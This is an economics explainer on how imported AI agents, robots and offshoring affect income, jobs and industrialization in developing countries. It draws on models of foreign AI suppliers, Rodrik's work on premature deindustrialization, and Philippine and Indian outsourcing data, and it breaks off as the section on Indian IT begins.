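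Suppose an accounting firm charges local clients $250 for a job and pays its staff $200 to do it. The firm then uses a foreign AI agent for half of the staff's work, which costs $60 and cuts its wage bill by $100.

| | Before | After, if displaced staff find no work | After, if they earn $60 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages at the firm | $200 | $100 | $100 |
| Owner's profit | $50 | $90 | $90 |
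| Displaced staff's new pay | – | $0 | $60 |
| Domestic income | $250 | $190 | $250 |
| Paid abroad | $0 | $60 | $60 |

The firm saves $40 and doubles its output per paid hour, but domestic income falls by $60 if the displaced staff find no other work. Domestic income would be unchanged if they earned 60% of their old pay elsewhere. If the firm passed the $40 on to domestic clients, they would benefit instead of the firm, but $60 would still go abroad. If the AI supplier were domestic, the $60 would stay in the country, apart from anything the supplier spent on imports.

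The country also needs $60 of foreign currency to pay the supplier. Unless it can borrow, it has to export more or import less of something else.

### Foreign agents in local services

*Burning the Bridge* extends this reasoning to a whole economy with three kinds of business. The tradable sector, which includes exporters, and local services such as accounting can both hand tasks to foreign AI agents. The third kind, which includes personal care, employs only people. Displaced workers can move between all three, and wages fall until they reach the lowest level people will accept. After that, further displacement reduces total paid hours.

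The country does not borrow, so it has to pay for agents with what it earns from trade. Its income is therefore

income = (1 − *μ*<sub>T</sub>) × tradable output ÷ (*γ*<sub>T</sub> + *γ*<sub>N</sub> × *μ*<sub>N</sub>)

where *γ*<sub>T</sub> and *γ*<sub>N</sub> are the shares of household spending that go to tradable goods and local services, and *μ*<sub>T</sub> and *μ*<sub>N</sub> are the shares of each sector's revenue that go to foreign agents. If local services use more agents, *μ*<sub>N</sub> rises. Tradable output stays the same when wages are at the floor, so income has to fall.

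In the Brazilian accounts that the model uses, households spend 36% of their money on tradable goods and 35% on local services. If agents took over a quarter of the tasks in local services, at 60% of what people cost, the model's formulas imply that about 12% of the sector's revenue would go abroad and national income would fall by about 11%. Local services would produce about as much as before with a third fewer paid hours, so output per paid hour would rise by about half. Paid hours in the whole economy would fall by 14%, partly because people with less income would spend less on work that only humans do.

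Two of the model's simplifications affect the size of the loss. First, firms spend a fixed share of revenue on each task, whether people or agents do it, so if the price of agents halves, firms buy twice as much work from them. Relaxing this assumption changes the size of the loss, but more use of agents in local services still lowers income at the wage floor. Second, only households buy local services in the model. In practice exporters also buy services such as accounting and logistics, so cheaper local services could help them sell more abroad and offset some of the loss.

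### The supplier's share of the saving

How much the country keeps depends on the price of the agents, which the model sets by bargaining:

price of AI = *ζ* × cost of local workers + (1 − *ζ*) × supplier's own cost

The supplier's bargaining share, *ζ* (zeta), is the fraction of the saving that the supplier captures. If local workers cost $100 and the supplier's cost is $20, the saving is $80. If *ζ* is 0.5, the two sides split the saving equally and the price is $60.

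Income at current prices leaves out the benefit of cheaper services, so *Burning the Bridge* also calculates value added at constant prices, which measures the volume of the country's output minus the agents it imports. With the Brazilian figures, adopting agents in local services lowers this measure too, unless agents cost less than about 15% of what people cost. A supplier with a bargaining share above about 0.15 charges more than that, however low its own costs are. For tradables, the threshold is about 0.66. For Mexico, the thresholds are about 0.17 for local services and 0.45 for tradables.

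An agent that costs 60% as much as a person would lower value added if it worked for a Brazilian accounting firm with local clients, but raise it if the firm exported its services. In Mexico, it would lower value added in both cases.

As a result, a firm can gain from switching to AI before the country does. A firm switches at the local crossing, when AI becomes slightly cheaper than its workers. But at the wage floor, the first uses in Brazilian local services raise value added only once AI costs 15% as much as people. If the price of AI fell 13-fold a year, the average rate that Roodman and Bye estimate, it would take about nine months to fall from the first level to the second. If the price halved each year, it would take almost three years. If suppliers kept more than 15% of the saving, the price would never fall far enough for these uses to raise value added.

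This result depends on the wage floor. If displaced workers could always find other jobs by accepting lower pay, cost-saving AI would raise value added at constant prices, and the damage would show up in wages instead. How far wages can fall is therefore crucial, but unemployment figures alone don't measure it, because people are out of work for many other reasons.

### How exporters can pay for their agents

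An exporter that cuts its costs can produce more and sell the extra output abroad, which brings in foreign currency to pay for the agents. A local accountant sells any extra output to people at home, so it doesn't bring in foreign currency.

If agents take over a quarter of the tasks in Brazil's tradable sector, again at 60% of the human cost, a larger share of the sector's revenue goes abroad. The sector's output then has to grow by 17% to keep national income steady. In the model it grows by about 20%, and income rises by 2%, although paid hours fall by 3%. In Mexico, output would have to grow by 5% but grows by only 3%, so income falls by 2%.

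Mexico does worse than Brazil because the model treats all income that does not go to labour as a return on land, buildings and other factors that cannot expand. This income makes up 80% of the total in Mexico's tradable sector and 42% in Brazil's, so Mexican firms appear less able to raise production. The assumption may be too pessimistic, since profits can have other sources. When *Burning the Bridge* instead uses estimates of how American manufacturers respond to prices, consumption rises in more of its cases, especially for Mexico.

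The gain for exporters also depends on export prices not falling. At the wage floor, a 1% fall in the price of Brazil's exports lowers national income by about 2.4%, so a fall of less than 1% would cancel the 2% gain. Competition from AI limits what exporters can charge for the same work, as trade theory suggests, so stable prices are an optimistic assumption for outsourced services.

### Why consumption can rise while income falls

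People with less money can still buy more if prices fall far enough. The following results also come from applying the model's formulas to Brazil, with agents taking over a quarter of the tasks in local services:

| Cost of agents, compared with people | National income | Price of local services | Total consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −11% | −11% | −6% |
| 15% | −11% | −25% | About the same |
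| 5% | −11% | −35% | +5% |

As AI agents get cheaper, income stays the same but local services cost less, so consumption eventually rises above its original level. A supplier with a large bargaining share prevents this by keeping its price close to the cost of local workers.

Lower income still causes problems when consumption rises. A government that has promised benefits fixed in foreign-currency terms has to pay for them from a smaller economy, while more people without work may claim them. The consumption figure is also a national total, so an accountant who loses her job may be worse off even if everyone else pays less for accounting.

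### Lost skills and higher renewal prices

The price of AI can rise after firms come to depend on it. In an extension of *Burning the Bridge*, people maintain their skills by doing the work, so a country's skills in the next period depend on how much of today's skill remains and how many hours people work now. If AI agents take over enough of the work, fewer people learn it, and returning to local staff becomes more expensive.

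Suppose a task costs $100 when local staff do it and $20 when the supplier does it. If the two sides split the saving equally, the price is $60. A few years later, the remaining staff are less skilled and would take 50% longer, so doing the task locally would cost $150 and the renewal price rises to $85. Even if the supplier's cost had dropped to zero in the meantime, the price would still have risen to $75.

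When firms all choose AI, they weaken the country's pool of skilled workers, the alternative that limits the price of AI. Each firm can foresee this and still choose AI, because its own decision has almost no effect on the pool. The damage may not appear in national accounts, because firms could spend the same amount on AI as before and get less work for it.

Competition between suppliers can prevent the price increase. If another supplier offered the same work for $65, including the cost of switching, the first could not charge $85. A large discount at the start could also make up for higher prices later. *Burning the Bridge* does not estimate how quickly people lose these skills or how long rebuilding them would take, so the size of the risk described in the extension is unknown.

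### A foreign supplier that sets its own fees

In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) examine the supplier's pricing in more detail. In their main model, a single foreign company can charge firms a fixed access fee and a usage fee for each unit they produce. Firms that adopt AI stop employing unskilled workers. These workers all find jobs in another local sector, but the added competition for jobs lowers wages there.

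The effect on real income is the product of three ratios:

real income with AI ÷ real income without AI = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^*α* × (*F* ÷ (*F* + *φ*))^(*α*/(*ε* − 1)) × (money income with AI ÷ money income without AI)

The share of spending that goes to the sector using AI is *α*, the access fee is *φ*, a firm's other fixed cost is *F*, and *ε* measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. The first ratio is the benefit of lower costs. The second is the loss of variety when the access fee reduces the number of firms, and the third includes the effect of fees paid abroad.

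Suppose AI reduces unit costs by 30%, half of all spending goes to the sector, *ε* is 3, the access fee equals the firm's other fixed cost and money income falls by 5%. The three ratios are about 1.20, 0.84 and 0.95, so real income falls by about 4.5% despite the lower unit costs. Without the access fee, but with the same fall in money income, real income would rise by about 14%.

Unskilled workers' real wages typically fall when cheap AI arrives, and can fall again if the supplier raises its price. A small increase does not persuade firms to give up AI, so the displaced workers pay more for the firms' products and do not get their jobs back. In many other models, a higher price for labour-saving technology helps displaced workers because firms hire some of them back.

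The supplier typically charges as much as it can without making firms return to human labour. That limit falls as AI spreads, because displaced workers accept lower wages and become cheaper to rehire. In *Burning the Bridge*, the loss of skills raises the limit. Wages can fall within months while skills probably take years to disappear, so a supplier might have less pricing power soon after adoption than when contracts come up for renewal.

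In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, cheap imported AI raises national welfare under what they call mild conditions, even though unskilled workers typically lose. In a simpler version, where the country sells everything at fixed world prices and everyone has work, cheaper AI always raises national income. Their more pessimistic results depend on high fees, or on local markets that can absorb only a limited amount of extra output.

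### Cheaper AI and informal work

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* gives a more optimistic result for total income than *Burning the Bridge*, partly because it models a different change. In *Burning the Bridge*, the losses come from agents taking over tasks that people used to do. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, the country already imports AI, and a 1% fall in the world price immediately saves money on those imports. This model also has no wage floor, so anyone who loses a formal job can find informal work, and no supplier bargains for a share of the saving.

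The simulation compares two cases, one where firms readily replace formal workers with AI (an elasticity of 1.5) and one where AI and workers are more useful together (0.8). Each figure in the table is the sum of the deviations from normal levels over 20 quarters, multiplied by 1,000. The figures can be compared for direction and relative size, but they are not percentages.

| | AI mainly replaces formal workers | AI mainly complements them |
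|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |
| External debt | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Wages rise in both cases, but they rise almost four times as much when AI complements workers. External debt falls because formal firms expand more than enough to pay for the imported AI. Countries whose exporters cannot expand as easily might have to borrow more instead.

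In this model, cheaper AI reduces formal employment only when the elasticity is above about 1.35, rather than the usual threshold of 1. The threshold is higher because cheaper AI also leads firms to invest in other equipment and produce more, which creates enough jobs to offset mild replacement of workers. It rises to about 1.88 if consumers switch easily between formal and informal products.

The welfare results are less convincing. They show informal labour income reducing welfare when AI complements workers, even though wages and informal employment both rise. The model also has a single household that does both formal and informal work, so it cannot show whether a person who moves from a formal job to an informal one is better off.

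### What the models take from data

Most of the models take some basic facts about an economy from data, but none measures how much work imported AI does there.

| Model | Based on data | Assumed or varied |
|---|---|---|
| Alonso and colleagues | A 15-fold income gap and a 4% robot share of income | How readily robots replace workers, and a doubling of their productivity |
| *Burning the Bridge* | Spending and income shares in Brazil and Mexico in 2014 | The share of tasks agents do, their cost, the supplier's bargaining share and the wage floor |
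| Athey and Scott Morton | None | All values |
| *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* | A 50% informality rate and typical values for Latin America | How readily AI replaces formal workers, AI's weight in production and the path of its price |

The Brazilian thresholds come from a model based on Brazil's economy before generative AI, so they do not show whether the country is gaining or losing now. They also depend on how the accounts classify businesses and income. The threshold for local services ranges from about 0.14 to 0.30 across the countries, years and classifications that *Burning the Bridge* tries.

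Public data cannot yet show which side of a threshold a country is on. A lower list price may mean that the supplier's costs have fallen or that it is passing more of its savings on to customers. Indexes of jobs exposed to AI count work that AI might affect, which can be far more than the work firms have given to AI. Measuring the effect would require records of completed tasks, what firms paid foreign suppliers for them, what local workers would have cost, and the suppliers' own costs. No direct estimates exist for Latin America of how readily firms replace workers with AI, so *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* infers a range of 0.8 to 1.6 from studies of which occupations are exposed. In the paper, the effect on formal jobs changes direction at 1.35, which is within that range, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

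## What manufacturing shows about automation and late industrialization

Nobody can yet observe how AI affects poorer countries over decades, but manufacturing has a long record. Cheap labour helped a few countries grow rich by exporting factory goods. Many others have since begun losing factory jobs while still poor, and economists disagree about how much of the loss is due to machines.

### How low wages drew factories abroad

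A clothing company can save a lot by having its shirts sewn where wages are low. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) compares a garment worker who earns $3 a day with an American who earns $150. If a shirt takes half an hour to sew, the labour costs about $9.40 in the United States and 19 cents abroad. Even if the lower-paid worker took twice as long, the company would still save about $9 a shirt on labour, which it could use to cover shipping, inspection and delays.

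South Korea grew rich this way. It exported textiles in the 1960s, moved into heavy industry in the 1970s and built an electronics industry in the 1980s. GDP per person rose from $67 in 1953 to $33,000 in 2020. The real gain was closer to 50-fold than the nearly 500-fold increase AI Frontiers reports, because American prices rose about tenfold over the same period. Manufacturing's share of jobs rose from low single digits in the 1950s to 28% in 1989, according to *Postindustrial False Start*, a column by the economist Dani Rodrik in BRICS Magazine. The same change took a century or longer in the first countries to industrialize.

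The simplest industries needed little capital, so profits from one could pay for the machinery of the next. Exporting also let Korean factories produce far more than Korean households could afford to buy, and it earned the foreign currency that paid for imported equipment. But many countries with low wages did not grow like this, and AI Frontiers also credits Korea's economic institutions and American support.

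### What Egyptian rug makers learned from exporting

Exporters tend to be more productive than other firms, but this may be because productive firms are better at finding foreign customers. Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman (2017), in *Exporting and Firm Performance*, avoided this problem by assigning export orders at random. They worked with Aid to Artisans, an American non-profit, and an Egyptian carpet company to find buyers in rich countries for handmade rugs from the town of Fowa. The sample was 219 producers, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exporting*, and a typical one had a single full-time worker.

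A randomly chosen group of producers received a first order for 110 square metres of rugs, about 11 weeks' work. They got more orders if the first rugs satisfied the buyer and the carpet company. The other producers received no orders.

Rug producers who got the chance to export reported profits 16–26% higher than those who didn't. Their output per hour fell by 24–28%, because foreign buyers wanted finer rugs that take longer to weave. Someone who measured productivity only by output per hour would therefore conclude that exporting had made them worse at their work.

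To find out whether the exporters had become more skilled, Atkin and colleagues paid every firm to weave an identical rug for the Egyptian market, using the same materials and loom. The exporters' rugs scored higher on every measure of quality and took no longer to make. Quality had also risen gradually, and most in the aspects of weaving that the carpet company had discussed with the producers. The exporters had not spent extra money or time on upgrading, so much of the improvement probably came from the advice that accompanied the orders.

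The experiment covered tiny workshops without automated machinery, so it is weak evidence about large factories. Egyptian customers with high standards might have taught the weavers just as much, although Atkin and colleagues note that such customers are scarce in developing countries. Still, the results suggest that a firm that loses its foreign orders can lose a source of training as well as income.

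### Factory jobs now peak earlier

Manufacturing's share of jobs usually rises as a country develops, then falls as people move into services. Premature deindustrialization is when this fall starts at a lower income than it did in earlier industrializers. This matters for growth because productivity in formal manufacturing tends to catch up with rich countries' levels even where productivity in the rest of the economy does not.

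The main evidence comes from Rodrik (2016), in *Premature deindustrialization*. He used data on 42 countries from around 1950 to the early 2010s and estimated an equation of this form:

manufacturing share = *a* × ln *y* + *b* × (ln *y*)² + population terms + country effect + decade effect

Here *y* is income per person and ln is the natural logarithm. If *a* is positive and *b* is negative, manufacturing's share rises and then falls as income grows. The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, such as geography. The decade effect measures how much manufacturing's share has changed since the 1950s for a country with the same income and population.

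| Countries | Change in share of jobs by the 2000s, percentage points | Change in share of output |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 | −10.5 | −5.9 |
| Developed countries | −9.6 | +2.1 |
| Latin America | −13.1 | −10.1 |
| Asia | +0.4 | +4.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa without Mauritius | −3.5 | −4.2 |

Output is measured at constant prices, and the changes for Africa are measured from the 1960s. The increases in Asian jobs and in developed countries' output are too small to distinguish from zero. Developed countries therefore lost factory jobs but maintained their output, while Latin America lost both.

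Rodrik then let *a* and *b* differ before and after 1990. The share peaks where ln *y* = −*a*/2*b*, which gives these results in 1990 dollars:

| | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share of jobs | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| Income per person at that point | $11,048 | $4,273 |
| Highest share of output | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| Income per person at that point | $47,099 | $20,537 |

The result for jobs is much firmer than the one for output. The 95% confidence intervals for peak income do not overlap for jobs, but for output the earlier interval is wide, running from about $20,000 to $112,000.

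Low-skilled workers bore almost all of the decline. In a separate set of 40 mostly rich countries, manufacturing's share of low-skilled jobs fell by four percentage points between 1995 and 2009, while its share of high-skilled jobs rose slightly.

### Trade or technology

Rodrik argues that technology explains most manufacturing job losses in rich countries, while trade probably played a bigger role in developing ones. His argument depends on who sets the price of manufactured goods.

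In a country that trades little, higher productivity makes goods cheaper, but people may not buy enough extra goods to keep all the workers employed. For example, if factory workers double their hourly output and customers buy 40% more because the price halves, factories need 30% fewer workers.

A small country open to trade can sell its extra output abroad without lowering the world price, so higher productivity at home should create factory jobs. In Rodrik's model, manufacturing's share of jobs in such a country moves in the same direction as

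change in world price + productivity growth in manufacturing − productivity growth elsewhere

where the price is that of manufactures relative to other goods. Suppose that productivity grows by 3% a year in a country's factories and 1% in the rest of its economy. If the world price falls by 3% a year, the sum is −1 and manufacturing loses workers, even though its factories are improving faster than the rest of the economy. Rodrik describes such countries as having "imported" deindustrialization.

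Differences between exporters of manufactures and other countries partly support this account. After allowing for income and population, manufacturing's share of output barely changed in countries where manufactures made up more than 75% of exports, but fell by 12.3 points in the others. Its share of employment also fell less in the exporters, by 8.9 points compared with 12. But in a larger sample of countries, with data from 1970, the employment share fell by about seven points in both groups. Trade therefore explains the pattern in output better than the pattern in jobs.

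The effects of trade and technology are also hard to separate, because world prices can fall when China exports more or when factories in rich countries automate. A Brazilian worker who loses a job to cheaper imports may have lost it because a German factory installed machines. Rodrik's model does not distinguish between these causes.

### Checking the peak incomes

According to a widely repeated comparison, factory jobs began to decline when income per person reached about $35,000 in early industrializers such as Britain and Sweden, but only about $1,800 in India. These appear to be two of Rodrik's figures, $14,000 and $700 in 1990 dollars, adjusted for inflation. They are not very reliable, and they come from a chart for which he picked each country's peak year by eye.

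The chart puts India's peak in 2002. Rodrik took most of his income data from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates for India are $1,270 in 1989 and $2,975 in 2008, so India's income cannot have been $700 in 2002. The chart puts the British and Swedish peaks in 1961, but neither country had reached $14,000 by 1973. Rodrik's column for BRICS Magazine has more plausible figures, which appear below with other estimates.

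| Estimate | Early peak | Late peak | Early ÷ late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrik's chart | $14,000 (Western Europe) | $700 (India) | 20 |
| BRICS Magazine | $9,000–11,000 (US, Britain, Germany, Sweden) | $2,000 (India) | about 5 |
| Rodrik's regression | $11,048 (before 1990) | $4,273 (after 1990) | 2.6 |
| World Economic Forum | $34,000 (1970) | $9,000 (2010) | 3.8 |

The last row comes from the World Economic Forum's *Should emerging markets still focus on manufacturing?* (2015). Its dollars may not be 1990 dollars, so only its ratio is comparable with the others. Factory jobs seem to peak at lower incomes than they used to, but the income at which they peak has probably fallen to between a fifth and two-fifths of its former level, rather than a twentieth. In today's prices, the figures in Rodrik's column are roughly $22,000 to $28,000 for the early industrializers and $5,000 for India.

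### Is manufacturing still a way to grow?

Haraguchi, Cheng and Smeets (2016) argue in *The importance of manufacturing in economic development* that manufacturing has moved rather than declined. UNIDO's *The importance of manufacturing* explains that studies of deindustrialization usually average each country's manufacturing share, so a small country counts as much as China. Suppose manufacturing's share of jobs falls from 15% to 12% in nine countries with 10 million workers each, and rises from 15% to 18% in a tenth country with 200 million. The average share falls to 12.6%, but the share of all workers in manufacturing rises to about 16%.

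Haraguchi and colleagues conclude that manufacturing's share fell in many developing countries because a few others industrialized so quickly. They also looked at developing countries of more than a million people where the economy grew by at least 7% a year for 25 years. Manufacturing was the fastest-growing sector in six of the eight countries whose 25 years fell mainly before 1990, and in six of the eight whose 25 years fell mainly afterwards.

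This shows that manufacturing can still accompany rapid growth, but we cannot tell from a list of successful countries how many others tried and failed. Rodrik also found that production had shifted towards East Asia, so the two sides disagree more about how to interpret the facts than about the facts themselves. Even if the world has as many factory jobs as before, that does little to help a country that wants to start exporting shirts if most of those jobs are in countries that started earlier.

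Later data are more encouraging. *A manufacturing renaissance?* (Kruse, Mensah and colleagues, 2021) covers 51 countries from 1990 to 2018. Between 2010 and 2018, manufacturing's average share of jobs rose from 11.9% to 13.4% in developing Asia and from 7.2% to 8.4% in sub-Saharan Africa, but fell from 11% to 10.3% in Latin America. Rodrik's column has China's share peaking at around 15% in the mid-1990s, while these data show it steady at about 20% from 2007.

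The African recovery looks quite different from Korea's growth. Small unregistered firms took on most of the extra workers, apparently to meet domestic rather than foreign demand. Manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.1% a year in the 2010s, and manufacturing's share of output fell slightly. The finding also depends on the sample, since Kruse and colleagues find no recovery when they use only the African countries that Rodrik studied. Some of the small firms use modern methods and may grow, but so far the region has gained factory jobs without the productivity growth that made such jobs valuable elsewhere.

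### Robots in rich countries

If companies moved factories abroad for lower wages, robots could lead them to bring some back. Economists call this reshoring, and three studies of it seem to contradict each other.

*Robots and reshoring* (Faber, 2020) found that employment and exports did worse in areas of Mexico whose industries faced more competition from American robots than in areas that faced less. *Robots, reshoring, and the lot of low-skilled workers* (Krenz, Prettner and Strulik, 2021) found more reshoring, measured as a shift from foreign to domestic inputs, in industries with more robots. High-skilled workers gained from this reshoring, but low-skilled workers did not. *Robots, Tasks and Trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers) found instead that as industries in rich countries adopted robots, they imported more from developing countries and increased their exports to those countries even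 more.

All three results can be true at once because they measure different things. For example, an American carmaker might use $100 million of parts a year, $40 million of them from Mexico. Robots then cut its costs, so it sells more cars and needs $150 million of parts. It makes more of them at home, and Mexico's share falls from 40% to 30%. Krenz and colleagues would count this as reshoring, while Artuc and colleagues would count it as a rise in imports from Mexico, from $40 million to $45 million. If the robots had replaced wiring work in one Mexican town while orders for other parts grew elsewhere in the country, Faber would find job losses in that town compared with the rest of Mexico.

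Robots in rich countries can therefore increase a poorer country's total exports while particular towns lose work. Faber's comparison between areas cannot show what happened to employment in Mexico as a whole, because robots may also have affected the less exposed areas. More imports from Mexico do not guarantee more jobs there, since Mexican suppliers may be automating too. Carmakers and electronics companies use many of the world's industrial robots, so these findings may not apply to clothing, where soft fabric is hard for robots to handle.

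### Bangladesh's garment factories

Bangladesh's garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024, but employment in the industry stayed flat, so exports per worker grew by about 8% a year. These figures measure dollar value, so some of the growth is inflation and some may come from more expensive clothes. The rest came from each worker producing more, partly because of better machines.

An industry adds jobs only if its sales grow faster than its sales per worker. Garment exports would have had to rise by about 11% a year, or four and a half times over the period, for employment to grow by 3% a year at the same rate of productivity growth. Few industries can sustain that, especially one selling clothes to rich countries that already buy a lot of them.

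In the data from Kruse and colleagues, manufacturing's share of all jobs in Bangladesh grew from 2000 onwards and was slightly higher in 2018 than in the early 1990s, so flat employment in garments did not mean that the country was deindustrializing. Garment exports also kept bringing in foreign currency. But an industry that no longer expands its workforce cannot move large numbers of people out of farming, as Korean factories did.

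Some experts predict that Bangladesh could lose as many as 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years, according to AI Frontiers. That would be a fall of about 6% a year. If exports kept growing by 8% a year, exports per worker would have to grow by 15% a year, almost twice as fast as between 2010 and 2024. If exports stopped growing, exports per worker would have to grow by just over 6% a year, so the forecast could come true without any acceleration in automation.

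### What carries over to AI

Rodrik's account of small open economies applies equally to office work, where AI used abroad can lower the price of a country's exports. The garment industry also shows why jobs and exports should be measured separately.

The cost of automation is less similar, because a factory has to buy, install and maintain machines as well as pay for AI. In a hypothetical example, a sewing machine guided by AI costs $50,000, lasts five years, runs 300 days a year and has to earn a 10% annual return.

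| Yearly cost | At today's inference price | After a 13-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | $13,190 | $13,190 |
| Maintenance | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Inference | $3,000 | $231 |
| Total | $20,190 | $17,421 |
| Cost per working day | $67 | $58 |

The fall in inference prices, which matches the yearly average that Roodman and Bye estimate, cuts the machine's total cost of $67 a day by only 14%. Where workers earn $3 a day, the machine would have to replace 23 people to save money before the fall and 20 after it. It would pay for itself by replacing less than half the work of one American earning $150 a day. If an AI service for office work also cost $67 a day and all of that was inference, the same fall in price would reduce its cost to about $5.

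If expensive credit meant that a factory in a poor country needed a 20% return, the machine would cost $79 a day instead of $67, before any extra spending on imported spare parts or technicians. The higher cost protects sewing jobs from automation at home, as in Zeira's model, but makes it harder for local factories to compete if buyers start to demand work that only the machine can do. AI Frontiers warns of this second effect and expects it to favour established manufacturers that are already investing in new equipment.

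Falling AI prices should therefore affect factory workers more slowly than people who do exported office work, which many countries now see as an alternative to manufacturing. A customer can switch that work to AI without buying a machine or moving a factory.

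## What has happened to outsourced office and call-centre work

If AI is starting to replace cheap foreign labour, the effect should show up early in exported office work. The Indian and Philippine industries that sell this work employ about 7.7 million people, according to the blog Under Development, and both have kept growing since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But they are adding staff more slowly than a few years ago, and economists disagree about how much of the slowdown is due to AI.

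### How office work moved abroad

Cheap international calls and the internet made it worthwhile to answer American customers' calls from Manila, because the phone line then cost less than employers saved on wages. A few companies had opened back offices in the Philippines in the 1980s, according to a World Bank case study summarised in Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). In the 1990s the country let foreigners own certain businesses outright and offered tax breaks in special economic zones. Its exports of digitally delivered services rose from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023, or about 11% a year.

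India built its outsourcing industry mainly on software, but it also had the most call-centre workers until the Philippines overtook it about 15 years ago. Low wages attracted customers. Rogelberg's 2026 Fortune article, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*, puts call-centre wages at $243 to $1,948 a month in the Philippines, compared with an American average of $2,866.

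In a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article, the economist Alan Blinder separated services that companies can deliver electronically with little loss of quality, such as accounting, from those that someone must provide in person, such as nursing. He guessed that the number of American service jobs that could eventually move abroad was two to three times the country's roughly 14 million manufacturing jobs at the time, or 28 to 42 million.

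Twenty years later, the Indian and Philippine industries together employ a number of people equal to 18–28% of the American jobs Blinder thought could move abroad. The comparison is rough. It counts workers who serve non-American customers, and some jobs that probably never existed in the United States because companies would not have paid American wages for the work. But it leaves out workers in other countries who serve American companies. Even so, far fewer jobs seem to have moved than he thought could.

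Blinder estimated which jobs could move abroad, but those jobs often stay. Managing people at a distance takes time, laws restrict where some data can go, and a foreign supplier has to find and train enough staff who speak the customer's language. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model treats such obstacles as extra labour, and a task goes abroad only if lower wages save more than that labour costs.

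Estimates of what AI could do have the same limitation. Rogelberg reports that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, judged 86% of a customer service representative's tasks to have high potential for automation, but that figure does not predict how many representatives will lose their jobs. Companies may close the gap between potential and practice faster with AI than they did with offshoring, because they can copy a working AI system without recruiting anyone. The tasks that moved abroad are also easier to automate than the ones that stayed, because they tend to be digital and easy to check.

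### Philippine outsourcing since 2022

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. Shares in the world's largest call-centre company then fell by more than a quarter in one morning. Investors expected client companies to soon stop paying for cheap foreign staff, as should happen at the export crossing.

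So far the Philippine industry has kept adding jobs, but fewer each year:

| Year | Jobs added | Growth in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 135,000 | 8.2% |
| 2024 | 120,000 | about 7% |
| 2025 | 80,000 | 4.4% |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 70,000 | 3.6% |

The job gains up to 2025 come from Under Development, and the growth rates for 2023, 2025 and 2026 come from Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026). The other two figures are calculated from the industry's totals. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) gives growth of 3.7% for 2025 instead of 4.4%. The difference may just be rounding, since growth from 1.82 million jobs in 2024 would be 3.8% if the 2025 total was 1.89 million and 4.4% if it was 1.90 million.

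Contact centres, which might seem the part of the industry most exposed to AI, account for about 89% of it. Their workforce grew from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, and their trade association expects 1.73 million in 2026 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*).

Most of the slowdown in hiring matches a slowdown in sales. The industry forecasts that revenue growth will fall from 9.2% in 2023 to 5.3% in 2026, a drop of 3.9 percentage points, while employment growth falls by 4.6 points. If AI were mainly letting companies make the same sales with fewer people, employment growth would fall much further than revenue growth. AI could still be having an effect, because sales also slow down when customers use AI themselves or demand lower prices.

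The industry's own forecasts show the same pattern. The IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), the main trade body, set targets for 2028 in a 2022 plan and cut them in July 2026. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) describes IBPAP's two new scenarios.

| | Revenue | Jobs | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
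| 2025 | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | $21,300 |
| 2028, old target | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, faster growth | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, slower growth | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, describes the change as a shift towards the value each worker creates (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). Yet revenue per worker in 2028 is almost the same in the new scenarios as in the old target. IBPAP has lowered its job forecast because it expects the industry to sell less, and its figures do not show workers becoming more productive than it expected in 2022. Workers could still become more productive than expected without bringing in more revenue if prices fall, because a worker who handles twice as many calls at half the price brings in the same revenue.

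JC Punongbayan, the economist who wrote the Straits Times article, sees the cut partly as a correction of unrealistic targets. Reaching 2.5 million jobs would have taken growth of about 9.6% a year, whereas 2.14 million takes about 4%, close to the 2025 rate. The faster scenario's revenue growth is harder to achieve, at 7.8% a year compared with about 5% in 2025. *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast* (Ayeng, 2026) gives the industry's target for 2026 as 1.97 million jobs, so the slower scenario's 1.85 million in 2028 would mean losing 120,000 jobs in two years.

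Employment totals may also miss people who have a job but no work. Philippine law lets employers put staff on "floating status" for up to six months without dismissing them, and labour unions say outsourcing companies do this when a client leaves. Ammachchi reports allegations that the American company TTEC put at least 1,500 call-centre workers on floating status, and that the Indian company Wipro did the same to about 400. Those numbers are small next to the 80,000 jobs the industry added in 2025, and former TTEC staff blame the loss of a client's contract, not AI. But companies rarely announce layoffs in the Philippines, so nobody knows how common the practice is.

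Outsourcing companies are still opening offices. Concentrix expects to create 4,000 jobs at a new site in Quezon City, and Omega Healthcare has discussed doubling its Philippine staff to 5,000. Companies do not usually open call centres where they expect to need fewer people within a year or two, although a new site can replace an old one in a more expensive city.

### Indian IT and its missing graduates

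India's technology industry is larger and more skilled. It earned $283 billion in the latest year that Under Development covers and employs 5.8 million people. Revenue is growing by about 6% a year and employment by about 2%, so revenue per worker is rising faster than in the Philippines.

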